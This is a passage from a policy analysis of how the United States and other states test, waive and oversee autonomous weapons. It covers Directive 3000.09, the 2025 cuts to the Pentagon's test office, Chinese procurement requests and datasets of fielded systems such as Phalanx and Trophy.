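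The strategy also affects the testing rules indirectly, because its waiver board can set aside any requirement that is not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing requirement, which the directive's own waiver clause does not cover. Finding out whether the board has ever done so would require administrative records.

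Congress had meanwhile made waivers of the directive easier to track. The Pentagon must now notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements for a weapon, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The notice must explain the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. A weapon that fits one of the exemptions needs no waiver, so it triggers no notice. It is also unclear whether a decision by the January board to drop a testing rule would count as a waiver under the directive. The notices go to Congress, so outsiders may never see them.

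On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an update and required him to review the directive every year afterwards. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was September 3, but there had been no public report of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

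It is hard to predict from the memorandum whether a revised directive would be looser. The White House told agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to supply the most advanced models without delay. It also required "rigorous" testing and set a demanding standard for robustness, defining a robust system as one that keeps performing outside its intended operating conditions. Hegseth and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard test methods, and the White House called for an AI test range if Congress funds it. A classified annex covers sensitive matters, and agencies will publish the test methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may see less of the new rules than they could of the old ones.

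The memorandum also claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gives no evidence for this, and the competitors' published rules contain too little detail to show whether it is true.

Reactions in Washington were divided. The June 2026 NOTUS news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, who feared the department would change its policy too quickly to consider the consequences. Horowitz, in keeping with his view that militaries want reliable weapons, was less worried about an update but still wanted Congress to put human responsibility for the use of force into law.

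The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create the incident repository, turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, although the text does not define such judgment. The bill's most important effect may be on waivers, because the January board could not waive a testing rule enacted by Congress.

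In early December the authorisation bill had not become law, and it was still uncertain whether the Senate's testing provisions would survive. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its own spending bill, still refers to the authorisation bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists floor action on a separate House version, H.R. 8800, and both chambers have to pass the same text. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and conduct, calls the bill "almost done". *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may help to explain why senators no longer wanted to leave such rules to the department.

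Hegseth has continued to shorten other procedures. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a November memorandum was meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons defend bases or vehicles and fire only at objects, so they were probably already exempt from the senior reviews. Ordinary buying and testing procedures matter more for them than Directive 3000.09.

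A single score for the strictness of United States rules would depend on the month in which a study measured it. The changes were also mixed, since the executive branch pressed for speed while Congress added reporting requirements and considered writing test rules into law.

### Rules in other states

The United Kingdom has the closest equivalent to the American rule. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which governs military AI in general, from office software to weapons. Its first part is binding on the ministry and the armed forces. Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Riskier projects need approval at a higher level, whereas the Americans first ask whether a weapon selects its own targets. An AI program that recommends targets to a human commander could therefore receive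 close scrutiny in Britain while avoiding the American senior review. A British policy statement from 2022 also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it doesn't define the minimum involvement required.

NATO has principles for military AI, but each member government decides what its own forces may field. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Two members can endorse these principles and still require different tests. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO called for a shared network of facilities for testing AI. This could reduce differences in capacity, because small members could use testing facilities that they couldn't afford alone.

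China's diplomatic papers concern which weapons states should prohibit. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks in Geneva, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate entirely without human control, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve by learning on their own. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, almost any weapon that a person can shut off would be acceptable. The paper sets no test standard for weapons that China considers acceptable.

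China has general rules for testing military equipment. According to state media, regulations that took effect in February 2022 set out a sequence of performance tests, operational tests, approval for service and assessment in use. On paper, a Chinese autonomous weapon therefore also has to pass operational tests before it enters regular service. The armed forces also have many technical standards, including some for software. The public record does not show how these rules and standards apply to machine learning, who can grant exceptions or what happens to a weapon that fails, and some Chinese experts have complained that test standards for military AI are weak. The gap between China and the United States on paper is still smaller than the apparent lack of a Chinese equivalent to Directive 3000.09 would suggest.

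Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI in 2022. Russian diplomats refer to it in the Geneva talks, where they argue that existing law is sufficient and oppose a new treaty. A concept of this kind sets out principles without specifying which tests a drone must pass or who signs the approval. Russia may have detailed rules that it keeps secret. Bondar and Mande claim that ethical and regulatory limits do not burden Russia. That may be true of its conduct, but the lack of a published rule does not prove it.

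India and Japan have published guidance that is mainly about trustworthy AI. India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework, which its armed forces launched in October 2024, asks developers and evaluators to consider reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. It is more a guide to evaluation than an approval procedure. Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in the research and development of defence equipment. Officials sort projects by risk, and high-risk projects go through a technical review and a legal and policy review, which rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons. The guidelines therefore apply early, at about the stage of the first American review, and other procedures govern the decision to field a finished weapon.

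Israel has not published a rule specific to autonomous weapons. Its forces have used loitering munitions and AI-supported targeting for years, so they probably have internal procedures for testing and approving these systems.

The table applies the eight questions to each of these states and to NATO. "Unknown" means that the public record does not clearly answer the question, so a rule may still exist.

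| | Public rule on autonomy | Realistic tests | Independent testers | Who approves | Waiver | Retest after software change | Legal review | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, for weapons | Yes | Major and selected programmes | Three senior officials, twice | Yes, for urgent need | Yes | Yes | Not under the directive |
| United Kingdom | Yes, for all military AI | In general terms | Unknown | Depends on risk | Unknown | In general terms | Yes | Unknown |
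| NATO | Principles | In general terms | Up to members | Members | Up to members | Up to members | Up to members | Up to members |
| China | Position papers | Yes, for equipment in general | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Treaty duty, practice unknown | Unknown |
| Russia | Principles | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Treaty duty, practice unknown | Unknown |
| India | Evaluation framework | In general terms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
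| Japan | Guidelines for development | Technical review | Unknown | Defence ministry | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for high-risk projects | Unknown |
| Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by its own account | Unknown |

The table measures how open states are about their rules better than it measures how strict those rules are. The United States and Britain have the fullest rows because they publish long policy documents. Israel has an elected government but about as many unknowns as Russia, so regime type alone doesn't explain who publishes. A state's security situation may also matter, since governments that expect to fight soon have more reason to hide how their weapons work and how they test them.

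The table also compares texts with different legal force. A US directive binds the Defense Department until someone changes or waives it. NATO's principles are political commitments, and a Chinese position paper is addressed to other governments. It would be fairer to compare the US directive with the internal orders of the Chinese and Russian armed forces, but those are not public.

### Legal weapons reviews

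A legal weapons review is a state's check on whether its forces can use a new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, China, Japan and Russia, but the United States, India and Israel are not.

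By the usual estimates, only about 20 states are known to conduct such reviews systematically. That is roughly one for every nine parties to the treaty, and the share of parties is lower still because the 20 include the United States, which is not a party and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The true number may be higher, since a state can review its weapons without announcing it. Many small states also buy all their weapons abroad and may rely on the seller's review, although the treaty duty applies to buyers too. A missing review procedure can therefore reflect a lack of lawyers and engineers, or of new weapons, as easily as indifference to the law.

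Autonomy makes these reviews depend heavily on test results. A lawyer who reviews an ordinary rifle can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. For the tank-hunting drone, the lawyer has to know how often it mistakes other vehicles for tanks, and where the army will use it. Suppose tests show that it recognises every tank but mistakes 1 percent of tractors for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 10 tractors, almost every vehicle it selects will be a tank. In a farming district with 10 tanks and 1,000 tractors, it will also select about 10 tractors, so about half its targets will be civilian. The lawyer may therefore reach different conclusions about using the drone in the two places, even though its error rate is the same.

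A lawyer who receives only the developer's test scores cannot make this judgment properly. The American directive partly addresses this problem by scheduling the second of its two legal reviews for when test results should be available. Lawyers in a state with poor test facilities may have to approve or reject the same weapon on much weaker evidence, even if they apply the same law just as carefully.

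A weapon can pass a legal review and still be unreliable. For example, a drone that usually crashes harmlessly into a field might be lawful but useless. A review can also restrict a weapon to certain conditions, such as open desert, so a state may comply with the law while fielding a weapon that would be dangerous elsewhere.

States rarely publish their reviews, and the treaty does not require them to. Britain has published a description of its procedure but keeps the findings confidential. Congress has begun to ask for more from the Pentagon. According to AGORA, the fiscal 2026 defence act added legal reviews to an existing provision on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

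### Stated standards and conduct

A written rule shows what a government will publicly require and who would be responsible if something went wrong. It can also show a change of priorities before any weapon reaches the field, as the January 2026 strategy did. It does not show whether officials follow it, or even understand it. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop", repeating a misconception that Horowitz described and that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had challenged before the 2023 revision. If the department's own representatives misdescribe its best-known rule on autonomous weapons, an analyst cannot assume that every programme manager applies it as written.

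GAO surveyed officials from ten US Defense Department AI projects, including target-recognition systems, about the department's six Responsible AI tenets, which call for testing and continued monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment. However, some of the projects were still at an early stage, and the department does not treat the memo containing the tenets as a binding instruction. The survey therefore suggests loose adherence to guidance, but it does not show how closely programmes follow Directive 3000.09.

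## Test offices, waivers and procurement records

A rule that requires realistic tests has little effect if nobody has the time or authority to check them. Staffing tables, lists of supervised programmes and procurement notices give some idea of how far a government puts its rules into practice. The United States has published a lot of this material, and much of what has appeared since 2025 concerns cuts to the independent office that checks its weapon tests.

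### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) advises the defence secretary and reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the trials. The director's staff approve test plans, judge whether the trials were good enough, and write their own assessment of each weapon. They also oversee live-fire tests of how well a vehicle and its crew would survive an enemy hit and how much damage a munition does.

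Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the decision to the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The M16 was rushed to troops despite known jamming and ammunition problems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

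The office's independence is limited because its director can reject test evidence but relies on military personnel to produce it. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that the military personnel who test weapons "ultimately answer to the service".

The staff concentrate on programmes on the office's oversight list. A programme can qualify because it is expensive, because Congress or the department takes a strong interest in it, or because it provides a critical combat capability.

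The office's verdicts are among the best public evidence on whether a military fields weapons that work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. Of the 26 systems assessed, staff judged testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four, much as in the previous nine years. Reasons for poor ratings included fielding systems early without operational tests and testing a version that differed from the one in service. Systems in either situation closely fit the definition of an unverified system.

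The staff also rated the weapons themselves. A weapon is "effective" if a unit can carry out its missions with it, and "suitable" if it is reliable, safe and available when needed.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

With only 11 systems, the 2025 figures are weak evidence of a change. If every system had the earlier 53 percent chance of an "effective" verdict, four or fewer would pass by chance about one year in five. The drop in suitability is stronger evidence, since it would occur by chance only about 6 percent of the time. But the mix of weapons also changes from year to year, and few of them are autonomous.

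Measuring a department's risk tolerance requires knowing both that a weapon received an adverse verdict and whether the department then repaired it, held it back or fielded it anyway.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to keep only the functions the law requires. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), allowed it 30 civilian and 15 military posts. He also put the office's senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days.

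Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, confirms that the office had 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025. By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45.

The size of the cut depends on the starting figure, and sources give several. The posts in GAO's table of the office's units add up to 89 in May 2025, but Warren and Norcross cite the same audit for a figure of 126. The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out posts in units that no longer exist. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and the other for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. If those directorates held the other 37 posts, both figures are correct, and the baseline is 126 for the whole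 office and 89 for the units that survived.

Other counts measure people instead of posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of 126 posts were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians, and CBS News counted 118. These differences don't affect the main finding. The initial cut was 76 percent measured against a base of 126 and 66 percent against a base of 89, and by January 2026 the office still had only a third to a half of its former posts.

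The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some turnover is normal, and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 records 25 additions and 26 removals. But the net loss of 92 in one year is far larger than any change in the preceding years.

POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* gives lower figures, 251 and 152, because it counts only programmes on the list for operational testing. The larger totals also include programmes that the office oversees only for live-fire testing.

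Some programmes had finished their tests, others had ended, and the office merged several entries, so the fall does not mean that the Pentagon stopped testing 92 weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the office removed the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb for attacking underground targets, after the Air Force successfully used 14 against Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In other cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee a programme. The services can still test these weapons, but the independent office no longer checks the work.

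POGO is most concerned about the XM7, the Army's new infantry rifle, which is also no longer on the list. Like the M16, it came with a new type of ammunition.

Although the list is shorter, there were almost four programmes per civilian post in January 2026, up from between two and three before the cuts, depending on the baseline. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months. Military Times reports a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which is a serious gap for drones that have to work under jamming.

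The office nevertheless approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025, up from 65 the year before, and completed 28 system evaluations, down from 29. Much of this work was done before the staff cuts, because the fiscal year ended only four months after the memorandum. The totals are therefore weak evidence that the smaller staff kept up the work.

GAO based its findings on risk largely on interviews with the remaining staff, who had personal reasons to object to the reorganisation. Military Times points out that the auditors found a greater risk of hidden faults but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached the troops. This is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would normally find such faults had lost more than half its posts.

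### Fast-track acquisition

Many new weapons go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a Pentagon route for prototypes and quick fielding that skips several of the traditional buying steps. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only about 15 of roughly 110 programmes on this route, or 14 percent, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them.

The figure is low partly because the law does not explicitly assign such programmes to the office. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to do so. A small programme for a radio or a truck part may not need the attention of a national test office, so 14 percent is not necessarily too low. The share would be more informative if it covered only weapons with autonomous functions, but the published count does not separate them.

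Staff at the test office feared that the services could choose the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Auditors recorded this concern but did not document a case. If this happens, a weapon could reach units early without a waiver, an adverse report or a breach of the rules, so an analyst who looked only for waivers would miss it.

Fast procedures also differ in how much they use testers. To make testing quicker and better, GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's test policies in December 2025, such as involving testers in planning a weapon's purchase and trying out successive versions with users. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, it had not carried out any of them by August 2026.

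### The Pentagon's case for the cuts

Hegseth argued that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he put the savings at more than $300 million a year. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes a department statement that the change "returns DOT&E to its statutory intent as an oversight body". On this view, the services had their own testers, and the central office had grown beyond the job Congress gave it.

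Hegseth gave a broader reason in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that soldiers may be in more danger without a new weapon than with an imperfect one. Like his later order to weigh risks as if at war, the remark mixes tolerance of risk with a judgment about need.

His argument is strongest where a review holds up an urgently needed weapon, and weaker where the delay has other causes, because the cuts then save little time and make testers more likely to miss a fault. Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have not found that testing causes undue delay or expense. The department could answer with the internal review, but Warren and Norcross were still asking for it in August 2026. They add that the department has acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's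 cost-cutting body, was involved. By May 2026 the test office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the changes had affected its work.

Hostility to the office predates Hegseth. Members of Congress tried to abolish it in a defence bill for fiscal 1996, and a draft provision for fiscal 2015 would have required it to avoid delaying programmes unnecessarily. Both attempts failed, but they suggest that some American officials and legislators have long regarded independent testing as an obstacle, whatever the written rules required at the time.

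### The withdrawn reports

In late July 2026 the test office removed 25 years of annual reports from its public website. POGO dates the change to July 30, and Warren and Norcross write that all the unclassified reports were gone by July 31. Visitors now need a Common Access Card, an identity card the department issues to military personnel, civilian employees and some contractors.

The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The concern is reasonable in principle, since many harmless facts can together reveal a weakness. But removing old reports does little to address it, because any foreign intelligence service could have saved copies years ago. On August 17 POGO found that many of the files were still available on the website to anyone who knew the address, and it published its own archive.

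The removal may also be unlawful. One statute requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and needs no distribution controls. Another requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website.

Future reports will matter more for measurement than past ones, because the latest covers only four months after the office was cut. The next will be the first to cover a full year after the cuts, and it could show whether inadequate testing has become more common. An official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether it would be made public. If it is not, any later fall in published failures may only reflect the missing reports.

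Secrecy about test results also predates the present administration. Officials under President Biden tried to mark the reports as "controlled unclassified information", which would have kept them from the public, but gave up after protests.

### Use of the senior review

The special review of autonomous weapons has left much less evidence. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, which could mean that no weapon qualified or that the department had waived it for those that did.

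Plausibly, no weapon needed senior review. Field experiments don't require it, and Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that the most advanced American projects were still experimental. These included the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed plane, and the Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship. Older defensive weapons with automatic modes, such as Patriot and Aegis, were exempt.

The 2023 revision widened the exemptions, which could keep the count low even as the number of autonomous weapons grows. A defensive weapon can now qualify when its human supervisor is elsewhere on a network, or when it protects an uncrewed vehicle. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be justified as self-defence. A robot dog that carries supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, as long as it did not target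 people.

Waivers would be more worrying, because a waiver implies that officials recognised that the rule covered a weapon and exempted it. Nothing in the 2019 statement shows that officials granted any.

Officials later became less open. In January 2023, when groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked the Pentagon how it had used the process, it said it could not comment on specific weapons. The refusal might mean that a programme had since entered review, or only that the department had changed its policy on such questions.

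The 2019 count is relevant to the claim that oversight slows democracies down. No weapon had undergone the review, so the time it takes could not have delayed any of them. To measure the review's effect properly, an analyst would need the number of applications, approvals, refusals and waivers each year, and how long each decision took. The new notices to Congress cover only the waivers.

### Chinese procurement requests

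China does not publish anything like the American test reports, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does advertise for suppliers. For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers used keywords and a language model to pick out AI-related documents from a larger set of procurement documents. The model then translated them and extracted the main details. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese originals. Their February 2026 paper concentrates on command, surveillance, communications and targeting.

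Many requests allowed only three to six months for the work. One was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for AI to help missiles tell targets from background clutter or to improve the homing of torpedoes. Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. That resembles the theory that autocrats automate because they doubt their soldiers' loyalty, although the PLA's doubts are about competence.

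The three to six months is a supplier's deadline, not the time until soldiers rely on the product. Most of the sums were small, and the researchers think that many requests were for experiments with low expectations of success. They found no requests for major weapon systems. Even a very cautious army can buy prototypes quickly if the failed ones cost little and never reach a unit.

The requests contain some performance requirements. One specified cameras that could recognise a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97 percent accuracy, and another set a limit of one false capture in 10 million. A request for software to detect faked images called for three benchmark data sets. A supplier could meet all of these requirements in a laboratory. The study describes no request for trials by ordinary soldiers under realistic conditions. The PLA might hold such trials after delivery under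 its general equipment rules, and it would have no reason to mention them in a notice to suppliers.

Many of the Chinese military's requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes new companies. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and a similar NATO programme, which have built ties with start-ups. The Chinese military therefore appears more cautious than its Western rivals, at least in choosing suppliers.

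The data have serious limits as evidence of who fields unverified systems. Most importantly, Probasco and colleagues have no information on how the products performed in tests or whether the PLA adopted them. The data also exclude classified documents, and the paper largely leaves out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover separately. The researchers did not count requests by task or technique because too many documents were vague or covered several at once. The original documents are no longer online and the paper does not cite them individually, so other scholars cannot easily repeat the work.

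### Comparing the records

The American and Chinese records describe different stages of a weapon's life. A Chinese request shows what a unit wanted and when, while an American test report gives an independent office's assessment of a weapon near the end of its development. Comparing a six-month Chinese software contract with the 25-year history of the F-35 would make China look far quicker, mostly because one is a small prototype and the other is a fighter aircraft. American contracts for small software prototypes would make a better comparison.

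A fair comparison would need at least four facts about similar projects in each country: the date of the contract, the date of any independent trial, the trial's result, and the date when units began to rely on the system. For large American programmes, public records have often supplied most of these. The Chinese requests give only an approximate contract date, so they cannot show whether China fields AI on less evidence.

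Comparisons among allies should be easier, because Britain's National Audit Office and its Australian counterpart publish audits of major defence projects. But these audits deal mainly with cost, delay and the delivery of promised capabilities, so a researcher would still have to extract each weapon's test history.

For now the records are most useful for comparing the United States at different times. The Pentagon's test office had at least 89 civilian posts in May 2025 and 30 a month later, under the same statutes. The change followed from a single decision by the defence secretary, so neither regime type nor a gradual shift in military culture can explain it. Congress has begun to resist the cuts. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, although the Pentagon's next budget proposed to cut its funding by two-thirds.

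## Which autonomous weapons were fielded, when and after what testing

Procurement records rarely show when a unit began to rely on an autonomous weapon, so researchers have instead compiled lists of the weapons, using brochures, press reports and arms fairs to work out who makes them, who owns them and what they can do. These lists cover ownership fairly well but include very little about testing.

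### The datasets

The largest list is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It includes 381 military systems as of April 2017, drawn from a search of 12 large arms-producing countries: the United States, Britain, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. A system qualified if it did at least one thing by itself in movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other machines, or monitoring its own condition, so an unarmed spy drone that lands itself counts. Only 175 of the 381 were definitely armed.

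Software helped with targeting in 154 systems. SIPRI sorted these by what was left for the operator to do:

| Role of the software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Finds targets, but an operator decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Helps the operator, but may or may not be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Passes information to others from a system not known to be armed | 24 |

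There were between 49 and 80 autonomous weapons in 2017, depending on how many of the unclear cases are counted. The appendix names 49 systems that can attack alone, but 14 of them have no recorded user. Most of those 14 had never reached a unit because the developers cancelled the project, had not finished it or found no buyer. One exception is the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that the army tried out abroad and then retired.

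Boulanin and Verbruggen tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found, but they warned that the list in their appendix was incomplete. They left out guided missiles and torpedoes because listing them all would have been a separate study, so the list lacks some missiles that search an area for a type of target. It also omits Goalkeeper and Aegis, two of the best-known automatic defences for ships, and gives a Chinese anti-aircraft gun a tracking range of 3,000 kilometres, presumably instead of 3,000 metres. The list has no column for tests and only one for a year, which is roughly when finished weapons became available but, for some cancelled projects, is the year of cancellation.

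Two later catalogues describe fewer weapons in more detail. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) covers 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions. Israeli companies make eight of these, American companies four and Chinese companies three. Two each come from Russia and Turkey, and one each from Australia, Britain, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan. The 2023 catalogue does not include Iran's Shahed drones, which Russia has launched at Ukraine in very large numbers.

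Watts and Bode describe each weapon's autonomy in words rather than scoring it, covering what the weapon can do alone and what its operator controls. They quote manufacturers and analysts, who often contradict each other. They never saw the weapons tested or used, and they caution that a munition may have an autonomous mode that no army has switched on. That possibility is a serious problem for any ranking of states, because the datasets mostly record what weapons can do, while the dispute is about how they are used.

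There is no comparable count for the years since. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes ten weapons chosen for their variety. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that the leading producers used to be the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel, but that companies from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have since become more prominent. It adds that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry is now building autonomous functions into its weapons. A new count would be hard to make because there are so many systems and developers can change a drone's software without changing its name. CSIS estimates that Ukraine alone uses about 400 types of drone, more than SIPRI's entire list.

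### Defences for ships and bases

The oldest autonomous weapons still in wide use are guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. On the American Phalanx, for example, a search radar picks up an object at about 10 miles, and the software checks whether it is getting closer, is on a path to the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. A second radar locks on at about 5 miles. The gun opens fire at about 2 miles, continues until the threat is destroyed, and then turns to the next one. An operator can override it, but the crew uses the automatic mode when there is too little time to think.

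Several navies developed such guns at about the same time, which makes them a good class to compare.

| Weapon | State | Development began | In service | Known trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AK-630 family | Soviet Union | 1963 | 1976 or 1979 | Little public detail |
| Phalanx | United States | Early 1970s | 1980 | Aboard ships in 1973 and 1977 |
| Goalkeeper | Netherlands | 1975 | Ordered in 1985 | Prototype tested in 1979 |
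| Type 730 and relatives | China | Unknown | About 2005 | Unknown |

The Soviet gun has two dates because SIPRI lists the original AK-630 under 1976, while Watts and Bode give 1979 for the acceptance of the AK-630M version. By either date, the Soviet navy took at least 13 years to bring the gun into service, longer than the Americans took with Phalanx. This does not support the idea that an autocracy rushed its first automatic weapons to sea. It also does not prove that Soviet engineers were more careful, because those years may have included idle periods and technical trouble as well as testing.

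The American record is the clearest. A first prototype of Phalanx went aboard a destroyer in 1973 and needed more work. A later model passed an operational test on another ship in 1977, and production began in 1978. Aegis, a much larger system that coordinates a warship's radar and missiles, went through years of trials on a test ship before the first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983. Crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship missiles. The Dutch navy ordered Goalkeeper six years after testing the first prototype.

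China, by contrast, could start from foreign designs. Its navy's H/PJ13 gun is nearly identical to the AK-630M, and Chinese engineers copied the French Crotale air-defence missile after receiving examples for evaluation in the 1970s. Copying a weapon gives a country a tested design without the test results, so it could field the weapon quickly and still know less about its faults than the original users did.

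Differences in how these guns are described may not reflect differences in human control. One reference site describes the AK-630M as needing no human supervision, whereas the US Navy mentions manual override in its descriptions of Phalanx. But the Dutch gun's maker also advertises that it does everything from detection to destruction automatically, and Boulanin and Verbruggen state that all such systems are meant to operate under human supervision. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) concludes that decades of developing, testing and using automated air defences have gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations, and treats this as a general pattern rather than one specific to a kind of state.

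These guns are also easier to test than newer weapons. A missile flying at a ship is fast, follows a fairly predictable path and looks like little else at sea, so a navy can fire at realistic targets on a range. Even so, some of these systems later fired at the wrong targets.

### Active protection for tanks

An active protection system defends an armoured vehicle by detecting an incoming rocket and destroying or deflecting it, often within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve the individual shot. SIPRI found 17 models. The first to enter service was the Soviet Drozd, in 1978. Israel's Trophy followed in 2009. Israeli forces used it in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles there than in Lebanon in 2006.

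The United States pioneered the technology but by 2017 had never formally fielded it. US officers worried about the very short reaction times, countermeasures, and explosive rounds going off near civilians and friendly infantry. This is one of the better documented cases of a democracy holding back an autonomous weapon over safety concerns while an autocracy fielded it. It is much weaker evidence of a difference between regime types, because Israel, also a democracy, fielded it too.

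The American position changed as guided anti-tank missiles spread and Russia became more active in Eastern Europe. The US Army began to hurry its purchases, and in 2018 it bought Trophy for some of its tanks. The system still posed a risk to bystanders, but American tanks were now more likely to face such missiles, and the evidence may also have changed, since Israel had by then used Trophy in combat.

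### Anti-radar loitering munitions

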